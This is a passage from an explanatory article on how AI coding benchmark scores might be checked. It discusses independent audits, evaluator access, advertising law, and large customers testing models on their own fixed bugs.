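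The Act also doesn't explicitly require audits of companies' evaluation procedures, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Miles Brundage, the former policy chief, thinks that regulation or international agreements could force AI companies to employ independent auditors. Brundage (2026) and many co-authors proposed four levels of assurance for such audits, from a time-limited examination of a system to continuous checks that could withstand deliberate deception. These audits would check whether safety and security claims are accurate, so they wouldn't automatically cover a coding score.

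Without a legal duty, each company decides how much access to give evaluators. For that reason, a member of SecureBio, commenting on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, hoped that the US government would require companies to allow tests before release. SecureBio now has access to Anthropic's evidence only because Anthropic chose to provide it.

Laws against deceptive advertising can apply to benchmark scores as they do to other product claims, but they are better suited to false scores than to the more common problems. For example, a developer that accurately reports 80% on a test with faulty graders hasn't obviously deceived anyone, especially if it discloses the settings it used.

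Large customers may therefore have more influence over coding scores than regulators do. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. A large customer could require per-task results and trajectories as a condition of the contract. It could also test the model on bugs that its own programmers have already fixed in private code. With 100 bugs and a pass rate around 60%, the margin of error would be about 10 points either way. That is too wide to distinguish two closely matched models, but narrow enough to show that a public score of 80% doesn't carry over to the company's own code.
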